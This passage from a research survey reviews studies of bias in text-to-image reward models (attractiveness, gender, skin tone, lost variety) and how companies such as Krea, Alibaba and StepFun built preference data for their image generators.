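People can also be biased when they compare images blind to check a biased scorer. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, told 47 participants that they were ranking AI-generated faces, though two of the four faces in each set were real photographs. The participants later rated how attractive each face was. Between the two photographs in a set, they tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, whether the instructions asked about image quality or aesthetic preference.

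The team used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, where the gap between two scores reflects how often one competitor beats the other. Generated faces with high attractiveness ratings scored 124 points above real faces with low ones, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, though by a smaller difference, they scored only 12 points higher. The first gap was 131 points when the question was about aesthetics and 117 when it was about quality. Changing the wording therefore helps a little, but a better-looking face can still win a vote between two portraits even if the image isn't better. Separate questions about defects and prompt-following would make this bias easier to detect.

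Preference-trained scorers have the same bias. The team edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as age and face shape, and correlated the strength of each edit with the scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, its correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger correlations. An edit may change more than attractiveness, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness labels on unedited photographs (0.35).

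Mannering and colleagues then examined the bias in image generation in two ways. First, they kept generators frozen and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score for "a photo of an unattractive face". With PixArt-α, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the image matched the prompt less, with a separate model's estimate of attractiveness rising from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1.

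Second, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a face generator with PickScore, back-propagating through the reward model in each case. Predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of training for both generators. The face generator also produced younger faces and a higher share of female ones. Training removed some artefacts too, which may explain part of the rise in attractiveness.

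As a remedy, Mannering and colleagues fitted a small correction that subtracts the part of the score that attractiveness predicts. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction needs an attractiveness estimate for every face, and any biases in those estimates affect the corrected scores. They did not train a generator on the corrected scores, so the correction's effect on a trained generator is unknown.

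### Sexual content, perceived race and skin tone

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, also adjusted the starting noise of frozen generators, this time with everyday prompts such as a person holding a phone. When they raised PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore produced the largest increase of any scorer tested. The cause may be Pick-a-Pic, whose creators acknowledged that it still contained some sexual content.

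For a second test, they searched for starting noise that gave, for example, an Asian woman in response to "a photo of a doctor", then adjusted the noise to raise the score. Of the images that a classifier first labelled as non-White, 89% were labelled as White after this adjustment with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Images first labelled as White almost always kept that label. When they lowered the scores instead, the original group usually remained, so the drift depended on whether the reward was raised or lowered. But adjusting noise along the reward's gradient can reach images that the generator would rarely produce, so picking the best of a few ordinary samples should have a weaker effect.

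*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tests selection directly by lightening or darkening only the skin in a picture and simulating best-of-four selection among the results. A standard skin-tone angle measures the shift, and positive numbers mean lighter skin.

| Scorer | Shift on 54 generated faces | Shift on 210 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
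| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

The aesthetic predictor and PickScore gave photographs lower scores whether skin tone was made lighter or darker, which suggests that they respond mainly to departures from the original picture. Xu concludes that audits on generated faces alone can get both the size and the direction of a bias wrong. This is sound for claims about how a scorer rates photographs of real people, but dataset builders usually select among generated images, where a rendering artefact can still change which ones are kept. The results don't contradict those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, because perceived race involves hair and facial features as well as skin tone.

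*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined a filter that developers have used, which keeps images scoring at least 6.5 on the LAION aesthetic predictor. As Xu summarises the findings, the filter disproportionately keeps images whose captions mention women and removes those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The audit found that the predictor's training ratings came largely from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. It measured the filter's effect on a dataset directly, but not the effect on a generator trained on that dataset.

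### A gender bias followed from labels to videos

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender bias from human preferences through reward models to video generators. They examined human choices between an image of a man and one of a woman doing the same activity. Annotators favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPD v2, while Pick-a-Pic users favoured women for 11 of 18. The team then measured the bias of reward models and used each model to train a video generator, directly optimising the generator's frames for a higher score.

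They also built two reward models from 2.94 million pairs that differed in the person's gender, plus ordinary pairs from HPD v2. The man was always labeled as preferred in the gender pairs for one model, and the woman in those for the other. The next table shows the average score difference between men and women for each reward model, in standard deviations. The last column gives the share of videos that showed a man when the prompt specified only "person" and an ethnic group, converted from the paper's gender index.

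| Reward model | Score for men minus women | Videos showing men |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence in these audits that a scorer's bias carries over to the generator. The reward models differed only in which gender was preferred in the pairs, and the generators ended up 33 percentage points apart. New labels can therefore at least partly correct a known bias.

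The size of the effect is harder to predict. HPSv2.1 has a much weaker bias towards women than the reward model trained to favour them, yet it shifted the generator slightly further towards women, perhaps partly because of its other preferences. A small score difference when the reward model is tested alone therefore does not guarantee a small effect after training. Correcting one bias can also leave another worse. With HPSv2.1, the chance that two videos of an unspecified person showed different ethnic groups fell from 14% to 10%.

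| Audit | Tested scorers alone | Searched or selected images without training | Trained generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, online reinforcement learning |
| Mannering and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, back-propagation |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu | Yes | Yes | No |
| *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, back-propagation |

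None of the six trained a generator on a fixed SFT or DPO dataset. The closest evidence is two results described earlier, the scorers' colour biases in the inpainting study and the rise in harmful images that Yang and colleagues found after DPO on Pick-a-Pic. Fixed pairs can pass a fault on to a generator, but nobody has measured how much demographic bias they pass on.

### Lost variety

A generator can score well on every image and still produce nearly the same picture each time. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (January 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues studied this loss of variety in online reinforcement learning. They represented each image as a point, with similar images close together, and found that the region covered by the outputs kept shrinking during training. Their examples from generators trained on PickScore repeat similar subjects and compositions.

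A weak penalty for departing from the reference model lets the generator's images become less varied, as the kettle example showed. Online sampling makes this worse because the penalty acts only on images that the current generator produces. Once a low-scoring kind of image stops appearing, nothing in training brings it back. A stronger penalty preserves more variety but also limits what the generator can learn.

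Liu and colleagues propose three changes:

- training on a subset of images with similar scores, so that outliers don't dominate the update;
- adding random noise to the prompt's numerical representation, mostly in the early denoising steps;
- rewarding an image for differing from others made for the same prompt.

The method produced 4% to 81% more variety than competing methods at the same reward, and its alignment with the reward was 14% to 56% higher at the same variety. Holding one measure fixed matters because a method can easily raise variety by making worse images.

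These results don't transfer directly to fixed datasets, where a single round of best-of-N selection limits how much more common any image can become. In Ferbach and colleagues' experiments with small images, repeated rounds narrowed the output much further, but mixing in real images helped preserve variety. For self-labelled DPO, He and colleagues likewise mixed human-labelled pairs into each round, partly to guard against collapse, but their main comparison uses preference scores, which don't measure variety.

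Evidence of lost variety in large generators trained on fixed data is indirect. In Lee and colleagues' 2023 experiment, fine-tuning on labelled images alone nearly doubled the distance from real images, a measure that rises when images lose either variety or quality. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to generate many images per prompt with the original generator, a version trained on selected images and a version trained on random ones. They could then measure how much the images for each prompt differ, while people judge image quality without knowing which version made each image.

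## What model builders report about their own pipelines

Companies that build large generators usually train the final version once, so their technical reports describe one process and its outcome. Krea 2, a generator from the creative software company Krea, ranked among the top ten on a public text-to-image leaderboard, but the ranking doesn't separate the effects of the architecture, the data and the reward models. The reports do show whether well-funded teams trusted a reward model to build their datasets.

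### Who chooses the winner and the loser

| Generator | Published | Candidates for a prompt | Who or what chooses | Winner and loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NextStep-1 | August 2025 | 16 new images | ImageReward | One of the top 4, one of the other 12 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Several new images, sometimes a reference image | People | Best and worst |
| Ovis-Image | November 2025 | 1 image from a pool, 1 new image | Several automatic scorers | Higher and lower combined score |
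| LongCat-Image | December 2025 | 6 new images | People | A score of 4 or 5, a score of 1 or 2 |
| Krea 2, first stage | June 2026 | Usually at least 1 new image | Not stated | Not stated |
| Krea 2, second stage | June 2026 | Not stated | People | Not stated |

*NextStep-1* (2025), from StepFun, describes the procedure closest to the kettle example. Its 14-billion-parameter model generates a picture patch by patch. After SFT, the model made 16 images for each of about 20,000 prompts, and ImageReward scored them. The team randomly drew the winner from the top four and the loser from the other twelve. They built a second set of pairs the same way after the model had added written reasoning to each prompt.

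This rule gives much narrower score margins than pairing the best image with the worst. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the average margin is 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.5 for the best and worst of 16. One pair in 48 consists of the fourth- and fifth-ranked images, whose order may be nearly arbitrary. But the top image is the preferred one in only a quarter of pairs, which limits the damage when ImageReward has badly overrated it.

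Alibaba used automatic scorers twice in building Ovis-Image, a seven-billion-parameter generator that specialises in rendering text. According to the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), about 90% of the images in the pool were high-quality generated pictures that had passed a filter based on HPSv3, CLIP, PickScore and related scorers. The rest came from an in-house collection of posters, illustrations and other designs. For each prompt, the fine-tuned generator made one new image, and several scorers compared it with the pool image.

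The pool image usually has an advantage in this comparison because it has already passed filtering by similar scorers. The pairs may therefore mostly train the generator towards the pool's style, much as Chen and colleagues did with professional photographs. Any bias the scorers share also enters the data twice. The Ovis team describes its preference data as a mixture of "human and model generated" data, so people may have labelled some of the pairs.

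For Qwen-Image, another Alibaba generator, human annotators picked the best and worst of several images, or marked the whole group as unsatisfactory. Some prompts came with a reference image, which could serve as the winner. If the generated images were much worse than the reference, the annotators marked the worst one as the loser.

For LongCat-Image, annotators scored six images for each prompt from 1 to 5. The team dropped the images that scored 3 and paired those that scored 4 or 5 with those that scored 1 or 2, so the images in every pair are at least two points apart. This rule produces no pair when all six images are good or all six are bad, unlike pairing the best image with the worst. If each image independently has a 60% chance of a good score and a 20% chance of a bad one, about 73% of prompts yield a pair. If the generator improves until those chances are 80% and 5%, only 26%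 do, and its developers need harder prompts or more images per prompt to get the same number of pairs.

The LongCat-Image team built reward models that detect distortion, signs of AI generation and misspelled text, and one that predicts human preference. They list DPO among the methods that use these models, but mention only human scores when describing how they built the DPO pairs.

### Krea 2, from hand-picked images to reinforcement learning

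The fullest recent account comes from Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, which Krea published in June 2026. After pre-training and a further stage on more carefully chosen images, the team used four stages to shape the generator's output:

1. SFT on a small set of highly aesthetic images that people had picked by hand.
2. Preference training on a large set of synthetic pairs.
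3. Preference training on pairs that only people had labelled.
4. Online reinforcement learning with several reward models.

In the first stage, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of the generator for different visual domains, then merged them. They found that once a dataset was large enough, its quality mattered far more than its size. Fine-tuning also reduced the oversaturated colours and texture faults of earlier versions. These findings agree with Meta's experience with Emu, but the team doesn't report the size of its own dataset.

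Most of the synthetic pairs in the second stage contained at least one image from the current generator. Lee and colleagues compare their strategy to delta learning, in which a model learns from the difference in quality between two outputs, even if neither is excellent. As with the damaged photographs, the way a pair is made can determine which image is labelled as better. Lee and colleagues don't say how they chose the winning images, so their report is not evidence that a reward model labelled these pairs. They also don't compare images from the current generator with older ones.

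Krea meant the third stage to calibrate the result of the second. It collected the labels for this stage in-house, from people who knew the generator's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. Such annotators know which faults to look for, unlike most hired contractors, but they may share the company's taste. In a talk transcribed in AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), Sangwu Lee, the report's first author, described preference training as the point where the team becomes "a little bit more opinionated" about the model it wants.

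This order saves the slow, expensive human labels for the end of preference training, when the generator is nearly finished but some faults remain.

### Falling likelihoods in large generators

During preference training, Krea saw the likelihood displacement that theory predicts. DPO made both the preferred and the rejected image less likely, and the gap between them widened because the rejected image's likelihood fell faster. Lee and colleagues saw this with several mixtures of preference data, so one faulty dataset is unlikely to be the cause. Late in training, the generator had drifted so far from what it learned in pre-training that it produced fine-grained artefacts.

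A fall in both likelihoods can be harmless if both images are worse than what the generator now produces, since the generator should move away from both. But if the winner is better than the generator's usual output, the fall means the generator is moving away from a good example. Whether the fall does harm therefore depends partly on how the developer chose the pairs.

Krea's remedy is STPO, a version of DPO with a modified loss and an added auxiliary loss. Lee and colleagues don't publish the formula or compare results with and without STPO, so other teams can't reproduce the method or tell how well it works. Adding a loss doesn't always stop the decline. TangoFlux's developers added the ordinary training loss on the preferred sample, and this only slowed it.

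Alibaba's Ovis team adopted the safeguard from *Diffusion-SDPO* and published its version of the formula. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's errors with respect to the network's output. The team multiplies the loser's gradient by

$$\lambda=\mu\,\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_l\|^2},$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the loser's influence. A small constant prevents division by zero, and upper and lower limits keep $\lambda$ in a fixed range. In an earlier example, the loser's gradient was 1.5 times as long as the winner's, the cosine of the angle between them was 0.9, and plain DPO made the winner worse. With $\mu=1$, the factor is 0.6 and the winner improves, although by only 19% as much as it would without the loser.

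The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* reports that versions trained without the safeguard frequently produced images with noise or artefacts, but it doesn't say how frequently. Still, two companies with different generators and different ways of making pairs reported the kind of damage that Fu and colleagues had described in Stable Diffusion 1.5, so displacement is not limited to small or old generators.

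### Krea's choice of reward model

For its online stage, Krea tried two designs for a general aesthetics reward model, both trained on human comparisons. One was a Bradley–Terry model that scores each image separately. The other was a vision-language model that takes two images and predicts which one people prefer.

Lee and colleagues report that the pairwise judge makes better use of a language model's reasoning. But the Bradley–Terry model is simpler and faster, and it cannot favour an image because of its position in the pair. The team chose it because it offered the best balance of quality and efficiency for scoring large numbers of images. The report gives no accuracy figures for the two designs, so it doesn't show how much quality Krea gave up for speed.

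A developer who labels a fixed dataset might choose a different judge. Each image needs a label only once, so the judge can be slower, and a judge that compares two images directly already produces the label DPO needs.

Three other rewards supplemented the aesthetic one. The first measured how well an image followed its prompt by splitting the prompt into requirements that a judge could check separately. The second measured text rendering. The third detected structural faults. The team built it because training only for aesthetics and prompt-following led to images that looked plausible at first but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General vision-language judges often missed these faults, which people saw easily.

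A general vision-language model used to judge images for a dataset will probably miss the same faults. The risk is smaller with a fixed dataset, though, because the generator can't keep changing its images to exploit what the judge misses.

### The objection to aesthetic filters

Krea's developers wanted a generator with a wide range of styles, and they argue that the usual automatic filters work against this. An aesthetic or image-quality model may reject a blurry photograph even if the motion blur is a deliberate artistic choice. Lee said in the talk that such a model would also mark down low-resolution footage from old cathode-ray screens, which some people like.

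The team therefore used quality scores in pre-training only to remove extremely poor images, not to show the generator high-scoring images more often. Lee and colleagues add that even an undesirable image can be useful if its caption describes it accurately, because the generator learns what to avoid when a user asks for something else. The early "Weird image." label relied on the same idea.

Krea also excluded AI-generated images from pre-training. The team found that even a small share of them biased the generator's output and in effect limited its quality, because such images are easier to learn than real ones. Other teams used synthetic images in SFT. The NextStep-1 team added pictures from other generators to handle imaginative prompts. The LongCat-Image team mixed manually checked synthetic pictures with real ones, and considered the consistent style of the synthetic pictures an advantage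 because it helped the generator learn people's preferences quickly. The two views are compatible, since a consistent style can both speed up learning and narrow a generator's range.

Human selection can also narrow the range of images. Qwen-Image's developers asked for SFT images that were clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic. A dark or soft-focus picture would fail that standard, and an aesthetic model might also score it low. Krea fine-tuned on highly aesthetic images and relied mainly on an aesthetic reward model in its online training, so its objection applies mainly to the early data.

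There is little evidence that Krea kept its variety. Lee showed four varied images that Krea 2 had made for the prompt "burning skull" above four from a competitor that looked alike. This comparison can illustrate a difference in variety, but it can't measure one because Krea chose the prompt and the images.

The language model that Krea trained to turn short prompts into detailed ones, another part of the system, provides better evidence about lost variety. Krea rewarded this model partly for the quality of the resulting images. To stop it from adopting a single safe style, the team also rewarded differences between images made for the same prompt. They tried gradually reducing this second reward, but the images quickly became less varied once its weight was too small, so they kept it throughout training.

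### Image editors and the newest releases

The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, describes a collection of 900 million text-to-image examples and 700 million editing examples. Cleaning, automatic labelling and two rounds of filtering left just over 100 million, which the team used to train an image editor through pre-training, SFT and reinforcement learning. Filtering on this scale mostly removes bad examples, which is a different task from choosing an SFT set or deciding between two good edits. The figures therefore don't show whether the team used a reward model for either of those tasks.

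ByteDance used reward models more directly for its image editor SeedEdit 3.0. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined the ordinary diffusion loss with a reward loss during training, so the reward could influence the generator's weights without first being used to choose images for a dataset.

Krea released its own image editor, Krea 3, on 15 October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (2026). A summary of the Krea 3 technical report on Krea's *FLUX 3* page lists data, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning among its topics. Krea therefore kept both preference optimisation and reinforcement learning when it moved from generation to editing. The summary doesn't identify who or what labelled the SFT set or the preference pairs. Krea's product page promises that the editor changes only what the user asks for, a quality that is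 harder for automatic judges to score.

Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX generators, released an open model on the same day. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that the 5.6-billion-parameter model came first in the company's internal evaluations, ahead of larger open models. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), from 3 December, cites third-party rankings and a generation time of three seconds. These results help customers choose between finished products but don't show how the company built its preference data.

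### From building datasets to scoring new images

| Generator | Who or what selected the SFT set | Who or what labelled the pairs | Reward models in online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextStep-1 | People, for the main text-to-image part | ImageReward | No online stage listed |
| Qwen-Image | People | People | Yes |
| Ovis-Image | Not stated | Several scorers, possibly also people | Yes |
| LongCat-Image | People | People | Yes |
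| Krea 2 | People | Not stated for the first stage, people for the second | Yes |

None of these five teams describes using a reward model to pick the SFT set from the generator's own images. Two used automatic scorers to label at least some preference pairs, and four used reward models in online training. For Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image, people built both the SFT and preference datasets, and the teams used reward models afterwards.

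HunyuanImage 3.0 may follow a similar division. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Uses Reinforcement Learning and Thinking Tokens to Better Understand Prompts* describes the model's SFT examples as human-annotated. It mentions reward models only for the online stage and doesn't name them.

Automatic scorers still help select the data for earlier training stages. Near the end of NextStep-1's pre-training, its developers applied stricter thresholds for aesthetics, clarity and match to the text to select 20 million images. The LongCat-Image team used an aesthetic model, along with human checks, to choose millions of images for the stage before SFT. In these pipelines, automatic models cut a huge collection to a manageable size, and people make the final selection.

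Krea provides the clearest evidence of change over time. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the company fine-tuned an earlier generator, released in 2025, on hand-picked images and some synthetic ones, then used preference optimisation on its own preference data. A year later, it had added large-scale synthetic pairs and an online stage with several reward models, which Lee and colleagues call their first major attempt at reinforcement learning. But Qwen-Image already combined human-labelled pairs with online training in August 2025, so these reports don't show the whole industry changing at the same time.

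The division is practical because people can label a fixed dataset once and at their own pace, but they can't score every new image inside a training loop. The online stage can be short. LongCat-Image's developers ran 4,000 steps of DPO and 300 steps of online training, and the Ovis team ran about 500 online steps, all on prompts for images containing text.

Online training also adds requirements for the prompts. Krea's team removed prompts, or used them less, if they were too easy, consistently too hard, or produced images with nearly equal scores. A method that learns by comparing images learns nothing from a prompt whose images all get the same score. Very easy and very hard prompts add little to a fixed dataset either. Krea looked for "hard but not hopeless" prompts for its prompt-expanding language model.

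Rewards also need revision as training exposes their faults. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes two stages of training. The first combined rewards for preference, faithfulness to the prompt and specific constraints. The researchers then examined how the best resulting generator had exploited these rewards, designed new ones to address those failures, and trained a second version. They also found that reinforcement learning was more sensitive to data quality than reward-model training was, so teams that use a reward model for reinforcement learning instead of dataset construction still need carefully prepared data.

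### What companies leave out

Krea doesn't disclose how many synthetic or human-labelled pairs it used, how often its annotators agreed, or how accurate its reward models were. These numbers would help other developers decide whether to copy the method. Without the agreement rate, for example, they can't tell whether the human-labelled stage corrected clear errors or just added the staff's tastes.

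The Ovis team describes its SFT set as a higher-quality subset but does not say who or what chose it. A reward model may have chosen it, so counting such cases as "no reward model" would make human selection look more common than the evidence supports.

Published reports are also a selective sample. Companies have little reason to describe a failed generator in detail, and they may withhold the methods that give them an advantage. If every team picked its SFT images by hand and only half the teams produced a generator good enough to release, all the published reports would describe hand-picking, even though it couldn't explain why only some teams succeeded.

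Reports of problems are somewhat more informative than reports of success, because a company gains little by inventing a fault in its own training. The Ovis team's observation about its safeguard is especially useful because it compares the same generator with and without a single component.
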